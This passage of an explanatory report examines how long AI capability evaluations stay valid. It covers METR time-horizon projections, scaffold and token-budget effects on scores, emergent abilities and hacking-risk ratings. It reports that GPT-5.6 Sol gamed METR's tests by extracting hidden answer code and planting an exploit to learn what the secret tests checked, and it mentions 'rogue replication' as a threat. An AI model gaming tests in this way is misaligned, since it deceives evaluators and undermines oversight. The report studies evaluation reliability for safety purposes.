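The worst case allowed for a starting estimate that was too low or for fast growth, but not for much of both. It was 2.3 doublings above METR's main estimate, and the projection allows about seven months of growth once the extra 60 days are included. If the main estimate was right, OpenAI's models could have doubled their horizon every three months and stayed within the worst case. If the true level was 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling any faster than about every six months would have exceeded it. From that higher start, doubling every four months leads to almost 20 hours, just under the ceiling.

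The 97.5% also covers only the uncertainty in METR's data and does not account for the chance that the trend breaks. METR warned that it could not rule out a significant break, and it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

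METR then had to explain why models with horizons below 20 hours would be safe enough. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and defend the resources they need to run without human control. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because in some areas checking AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its test tasks. For example, models that could solve hard hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

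Naam (2026) later argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is very large. He compared horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. If a threshold depends on real research work, old findings of low risk could stay valid much longer than the benchmark suggests. However, Naam's multiples depend on horizons that nobody measured directly, and the gap may close.

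Some of METR's evidence that real-world benefits trail test scores went out of date quickly. METR cited its study from early 2025, which found little or no productivity gain for experienced programmers using AI, but the models in that study were already most of a year old. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, reports that newer models do speed programmers up materially. The true gain was probably larger than the data showed, because some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. That is still far from a tenfold gain, so METR's conclusion about risk still holds.

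### What had happened by April

OpenAI's released models stayed below the worst-case bound under METR's usual scoring. METR measured horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, both about half the bound. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear. An AI-generated news item by Smith reports that its horizon was about 5.7 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and about 13 hours, just under the bound, when it counted cheating as success.

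Other companies moved faster. METR first put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, above the worst case for OpenAI. It later revised this to about 12 hours, and said in its progress report that it had corrected a modelling error during this period. The revised estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

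The next model exceeded the worst case. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours because only five of its 228 tasks take that long or longer.

METR based the projection on OpenAI's growth rate and made it for OpenAI's models, so this does not mean it failed. Anthropic also started ahead. On METR's newer set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Anthropic went from there to 16 hours in about four months, which is 1.6 doublings, or one every two and a half months. That is quick, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the true pace could have been much slower or faster. The safer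 conclusion is that a bound for one developer shouldn't be used to decide which risk domains another can skip.

The change in tasks complicates the comparison even for OpenAI. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. When it retested older models, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

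A bound of 13 hours 25 minutes on the old tasks would therefore be different on the new ones. If it rose as much as Opus 4.5's estimate did, it would become about 15 hours. If it rose as much as GPT-5's did, it would become about 21 hours, and even Mythos Preview's 16 hours would not clearly exceed it. For OpenAI's released models, the change makes the projection look safer, because they stayed below the original bound even when METR measured them on the new tasks, which tended to give recent models higher estimates.

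The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a change in an evaluator's tasks could cut the remaining time an old result stays valid by about a fifth, even if no model had improved.

The released models also leave out part of what METR set out to bound, because its extra 60 days were meant to cover systems OpenAI had not released. METR lists no evaluation reports on OpenAI models between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. It did measure models in between for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that covers public models, but it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available clue about OpenAI's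 internal models in April 2026, since METR's 60-day allowance would put an equally capable system inside the company late that month. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was extremely hard to measure.

METR could also partly see in advance that its test, as it then stood, might not measure high enough to check a projection with a 20-hour ceiling. In November it had calculated how high the test could reach by imagining an agent that did as well on each task as the best model for that task. That agent scored about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures were below the 20-hour ceiling, and METR considered both biased upwards.

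### Forecasts that expired early

People close to the data have also underestimated the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a forecast she made in mid-January, before the release of Opus 4.6. The long-run trend implied a best horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so her median allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. Lee calculated in April that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027.

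METR published its updated evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person) are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The updated suite includes much longer tasks, so the new time horizons may again not match the earlier ones exactly.

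Even so, the update is enough to compare the forecasts in the worked example. Starting from November 2025, the seven-month doubling time predicted OpenAI's first 20-hour model in mid-2027, which was far too late. The four-month doubling time predicted it in about November 2026, but by then GPT-6 Astra was already at roughly twice the 20-hour level. A doubling time of three and a half months predicted September 2026, which is closer. A developer that had chosen the seven-month trend, the longest and best established with six years of data, would have trusted its old result for at least eight months too long.

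### When the trend replaced the measurement

In METR's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

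None of the three methods is obviously correct. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a skill the task was not designed to measure, though finding a hidden flaw in a test may be relevant to hacking. A comparison of three OpenAI models shows that the choice used to matter much less. The last column converts the difference into time at four months per doubling.

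| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success | Difference in doublings | Difference in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2h42m | 3h50m | 0.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 1.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 4.5 | over 18 |

A decision about scoring changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result more than a year and a half of progress would. With a threshold of 40 hours, the formula would leave about seven months if an evaluator used the lower figure, but the upper figure would mean that the model had crossed the threshold long ago.

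METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It was therefore relying partly on the record of earlier models to judge the new one, after the test meant to check that record had failed.

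When a test gives results that differ by a factor of more than 20, there is a decent case for giving more weight to what evaluators already knew. Only a few months earlier, the time horizons of OpenAI's previous models had been measured at 5 to 13 hours, depending on the scoring. A true horizon of 270 hours would have required at least four more doublings in that time, and such a jump would probably have shown up in the other benchmarks too.

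The trend cannot show whether it has broken. METR had named a break in the trend as the main risk to its November projection, and the horizon test was its main way of detecting one. The other benchmarks were partly independent evidence, but they came from the developer, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may well cheat on other tests. The trend also supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to, because Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours or more in March. Sol could therefore have been far above 11.3 hours without being significantly beyond the best existing systems.

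OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both this report and the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### From test scores to the pace of research

By September 2026, METR was relying on a different kind of test. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and evaluated it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks are too few to fit a horizon curve, so this kind of test cannot produce the single number used in the formula. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

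METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 performed at or slightly above the level of Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research, and was still far from able to replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company described the outside testing as consistent with its finding. METR stressed that it had not tried to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

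The pace of research affects how long old results last, because the formula assumes a constant doubling time. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that pace with much greater access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's September statement, because the twofold figure includes speed-ups from every cause and Anthropic was referring only to those caused by AI.

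Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also relies on a general capability index, which may not rise at the same rate as time horizons.

If horizons did speed up by the same factor, however, a finding that was valid for 12 months at the earlier pace would last six months at twice that pace, and between four and nine months across METR's range. These periods would be too long if the pace kept rising after the developer calculated them.

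## Why the next test can score far above the last one

A new test may give a far higher score than the last one because testers have learned to get more out of the same model, or because the developer has built a better model. In the first case, the old score was too low from the start, and a skilled attacker could already have gotten more out of the model than the score showed. In the second, the old score may have been accurate at the time and then gone out of date. Retesting sooner helps a developer notice that a new model is more capable, but it doesn't help if testers underestimate every model in the same way.

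### Getting more out of the same model

Some techniques improve a finished model without repeating its expensive initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews several, including web browsers and other tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of extra training. To compare them, the paper expresses each improvement as an increase in training computation, much as Anthropic did with Effective Compute. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is the computation needed to train an unimproved model that performs as well as the improved one.

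One technique in the review was teaching a model to use tools. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Most of the techniques in the review helped more than a fivefold increase would have. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the initial training, though some techniques made the model take 100 times as much computation to run. A single technique that needs little extra training could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold increase that once triggered a new full assessment at Anthropic.

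That comparison overstates the techniques' value, because each tends to help in a narrow area, while more initial training helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. But they noticed that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, so a scaffold that didn't help an old model may still help the next one.

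Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, found this pattern when they repeated part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Meta had concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence. In its tests, each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically hard, and built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model browse the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and find out whether its input had worked.

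In Meta's buffer overflow tasks, a model has to make a program print a result it should never produce, by feeding it more data than its memory can hold. The scores in the table are out of 1.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

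For GPT-4 Turbo, the tools and the room to reason helped far more than extra attempts. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Naptime made almost no difference. The original prompt had also never told the models to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Retests can also exaggerate a model's ability. On a second group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but some of those tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They also thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, much of which is finding where to look in a large system. Meta's scores were far too low, but its conclusion about practical impact was probably right at the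 time.

### How much of a rise comes from the scaffold

Scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level, rose quickly in 2024. Google DeepMind reported 29% in March, and the paper on EnIGMA, a specialised scaffold, reported 72% in September. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with a simple design in which the model writes down a thought, issues a command, reads the result and repeats.

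Scaffolds explain only part of that rise. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while Turtayev and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the early reasoning model o1-preview to plan, and allowed five attempts at each puzzle. They also left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. Leaving these out could by itself shift a score by several points. GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles in both the benchmark's original test and a rerun by Turtayev and colleagues, but its score was 40% in the original, which had 100 puzzles, and 47% in the rerun, which had 85.

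The paper also compares different setups using the same model. With the benchmark's original agent and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles. Ten attempts raised that to 43. With the new design and five attempts, GPT-4o alone solved 79, and having o1-preview do the planning added only two more. A few weeks of fairly ordinary engineering had therefore tripled GPT-4o's score.

GPT-4o may have remembered some answers from its training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy. The researchers could not determine whether it had remembered any of them. But remembered answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 26 to 79, because GPT-4o had the same training in both tests.

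With the original agent, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 puzzles. A developer that used this agent as a light check would have concluded that hacking ability had fallen, and might have skipped the domain even though GPT-4o could solve 79 puzzles.

### The effect of a larger inference budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens or steps a model may use on a task to keep tests affordable. These caps used to have little effect on the accuracy of hacking tests, because many models stopped improving early when they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released from November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved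 about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

At that 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost about $10, which almost any attacker could afford. Evaluators pay much more because they run many tasks and make several attempts at each.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. An evaluator who tested only at 2 million tokens could not tell that the score was still rising.

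AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons measured at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget added as much as 13 months of progress.

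Models also seemed to improve faster with the larger budget, which made AISI's trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. A likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens: thousands for work that takes a person a minute, but millions for an hour's work. A fixed cap therefore stops the longest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to finish those tasks given enough tokens. This is a problem for anyone who corrects an old score by a fixed amount, because a tight budget that kept the last model from finishing 5 tasks may keep the next one from finishing 15.

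A larger inference budget raises scores much more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with larger ones on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
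|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens did improve performance on them, by about 25%. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were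 still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget were probably below what they could do.

In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, and in all the hacking runs, the software helped the model by reporting whether an attempt had succeeded and letting it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, because attackers can often see whether a break-in has worked. It would be much less realistic for a biology question that someone could answer only by running an experiment.

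More tokens and specialised scaffolds do not always help. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Most of METR's tasks were much shorter than AISI's hardest ones, which may partly explain why METR's results differed from AISI's. OpenAI's Codex scaffold did worse than METR's own, and METR suspects this is because OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. A simple scaffold that automatically condensed the model's earlier work also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, though METR had spent far less time refining it.

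Evaluators can't assume that a model will score highest in its developer's own product. They have to try several scaffolds, and even then the best score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### Why reasoning training lifts some skills more than others

The other cause of a jump is a better model, and the largest recent change in how developers build models is reasoning training. The developer gives a model many problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out long attempts, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Over many rounds, models can learn to break problems into parts, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that are not working.

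This method needs a reliable way to mark answers. A program can test code by running it and can compare a maths answer with the known solution. Judging whether an essay is persuasive or a laboratory plan would work is slower and less certain. The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about its newest puzzle test, that reasoning models can automate a subject when the underlying model already knows enough about it and the subject offers exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

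By that account, reasoning training should raise hacking ability quickly, because a test program can confirm that an attack worked. The ability to plan biology laboratory experiments should improve more slowly. But a company with enough money can make skills in a new subject improve quickly by collecting the relevant knowledge and building automatic checks. Outsiders may not know about this work, but the developer should take it into account before reusing an old score.

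In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress. It used four measures: its own general capability index, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date and checked how well they predicted results over the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the check.

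Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. A developer that had drawn a line through its older models' results would have missed both changes.

Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact pace is uncertain. The change is also hard to attribute to reasoning training alone, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets within the same few months. Some of the apparent gain from better models may have come from running them longer.

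WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Epoch warns that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily, and that other skills may not have sped up as much. This is a reason to distrust old hacking scores sooner than old biology scores, but the evidence is indirect because none of the four measures covers a whole risk domain.

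Forecasts based on the size of a model's initial training run can miss changes in later training (post-training). To account for these changes, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the high scores that current post-training can reach from a given amount of initial computation. It also tracks whether that upper limit moves over time. If it does, an old estimate for a training run of the same size is out of date.

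### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games played on a grid. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. By November, a model had scored 100%. Better models and better ways of using them both contributed to that rise.

OpenAI investigated the low scores in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from the start. The software also deleted the earliest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,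 and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. ARC Prize has since begun to publish results from both standard and adapted setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one that used OpenAI's method of keeping past reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, but Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this score required the adapted setup. Its standard score was 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

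| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same setup, and the adapted setup added another 37 points with the model unchanged. Comparing 7.8% directly with 99.9% credits the new model with both gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting the higher figure, but its headline overstates the setup's role, because the model alone accounts for most of the rise.

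ARC Prize's standard setup is better for ranking models, but a developer judging danger needs the highest score it can get from a model, because attackers can use whatever settings work best.

The table also shows that extrapolating from scores near zero can badly underestimate the next score. A developer that saw scores of 0.2%, 0.4% and 7.8%, and assumed the next gain would match the last, would have expected about 15%. GPT-6 Astra scored four times that. Some of the gain could have come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such training happened with its two earlier tests, but it designed this test's private games to differ from the public ones.

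ARC Prize found that once leading models had worked out how a game functioned, they usually played about as efficiently as people. It had expected models that solved the games to need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Small improvements in working out the rules could therefore have produced large jumps in the score.

### Are sudden abilities real?

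In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are missing in smaller models and appear in larger ones. On some tasks, models below a certain size score no better than chance, so evaluators can't predict from those scores that larger models will succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness comes from how researchers score the tasks, and that a different measure can show steady improvement.

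Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one attack in 1,000. At 80% per step it completes 11% of attacks, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Scores on a test that counts only complete attacks will therefore stay near zero and then rise rapidly, even if the model's success rate on each step improves gradually.

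Both measures matter for risk. An attacker needs the whole attack to work, so a rapid rise in complete successes is a real increase in danger, even if each step improves only gradually. But if the steps do improve gradually, testers who measure them can anticipate the rise. The practical disagreement is about whether every dangerous ability has a measure that shows gradual improvement, and whether anyone will find it in time.

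The evidence suggests that improvements in test scores are often hard to predict, at least with current methods. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores rose smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as models got better at predicting text, which is what initial training teaches them.

The other 61% included sudden jumps, but also tasks on which scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three followed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common sense, for example, scores rose cleanly in one study but moved up and down in the other. A developer should therefore use its own models and methods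 to check that a trend holds on the test it plans to extrapolate.

A more recent review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), concludes that well-chosen measures can remove some but not all of this irregularity. It also cites work showing that skill at predicting text closely tracks task performance as long as the initial training data stays the same. This supports reusing results between closely related models and gives developers another reason to retest when they change that data.

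### What a score near zero can mean

A test cannot distinguish between two models that both score zero on it. In the ten-step example, one model might get 60% of the steps right and another 10%. The first would complete about one attack in 165 and the second essentially none. Both would probably score zero on a test with 20 attempts, even though the first is much closer to being dangerous.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to see some of these hidden differences. They gave models part of the solution to each problem and varied how much they revealed. On a set of school maths problems, models in one family scored close to zero without hints until their training computation reached about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation already scored above 7%, and larger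 models generally did better.

The hinted scores also improved forecasts. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the unhinted score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

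This shows that models can make measurable progress while their ordinary scores stay near zero. The method has a short track record, limited to maths and exam questions, and most versions require a worked solution. It also predicts the scores of larger models within one family, so a forecast made before a developer introduced reasoning training could still be far too low.

A score near zero may also reflect the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the human number of moves by the model's and squaring the result. The foundation ends a run at five times the human number. A model that worked out all the rules and finished every level of every game at that pace would score only 4%.

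Sometimes a model needs only a better scaffold to score far higher. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, the model scored 0% with the standard setup and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had built for a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with both. The standard scores alone could not have shown which game the scaffold would help with.

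A low score is more informative when testers have given the model many tokens to work with and credit for partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues include results from The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI divides into 32 steps and estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off while still low, which is good evidence that it was far from completing the attack. That result is much weaker evidence about the models that followed. Claude Mythos Preview, released about seven months later, completed most of the steps on average.

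## Hacking ability: early low ratings and what followed

In 2024, OpenAI rated the hacking risk from GPT-4o and o1 as Low, the bottom of the four levels in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, 14 months after releasing the full version of o1, it treated a model's hacking risk as High, two levels above Low, for the first time. The evidence published in between bears on whether each Low rating was wrong at the time, was right but soon went out of date, or rested on tests that were too easy.

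### Low ratings and Google's alert

The Low ratings were probably right about the danger at the time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025.

Test scores from that period were less reliable than the ratings. A simple scaffold change tripled the number of high-school hacking puzzles that GPT-4o solved, so testers could easily have underestimated its ability. But those puzzles are much easier than a serious attack, so even a large underestimate would probably not have changed the ratings.

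The old scale also showed when a model moved from Low to Medium. OpenAI dropped both levels in April 2025 and kept only High and Critical. Since then, a model that can barely hack and a model a few months of progress short of the High threshold have both counted as "below High".

Google sets an alert level below its actual threshold to give an intermediate warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for hacking in 2025, and Google responded by testing more often. Later versions also stayed below the threshold, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached only the alert level in 2026.

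If an alert comes a year or more early, the company has to do some extra testing, which is reasonable for a safety buffer. Google's tests might instead be missing some of what its models can do, but an outside test partly supports its ratings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios built by Irregular.

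### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, just below High

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card* (September 2025) describes the model as better at hacking than its predecessors but below High. OpenAI's next decision was closer, and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) explains it in detail.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection.

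OpenAI used three tests to look for these skills. In the first, models solve professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles by breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It gave the model 12 attempts at each puzzle, and the model solved about 76%. The second, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications and counts only single attempts, because it is meant to measure consistency. The model scored about 80%. The third is a set of simulated networks. To pass one, a model has to complete an entire attack at least once in 16 attempts. Of the eight networks with a reported result, the model passed six and partly completed a seventh.

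All three tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target. The simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI therefore treated excellent results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. A failure on tests like these is more informative than a success, because a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard version too.

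OpenAI kept the model below High mainly because it was inconsistent. The company's experts considered the flaws in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward, yet the model missed about a fifth of them. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with large-scale hacking. That argument is convincing for a spy who has to stay hidden for months, but less so for a criminal who can try thousands of targets and needs only a few attacks to work.

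Irregular tested the same model and found no improvement over GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 29, including one hard one. But in OpenAI's own tests, the new model passed all four of the simulated networks that GPT-5 had failed.

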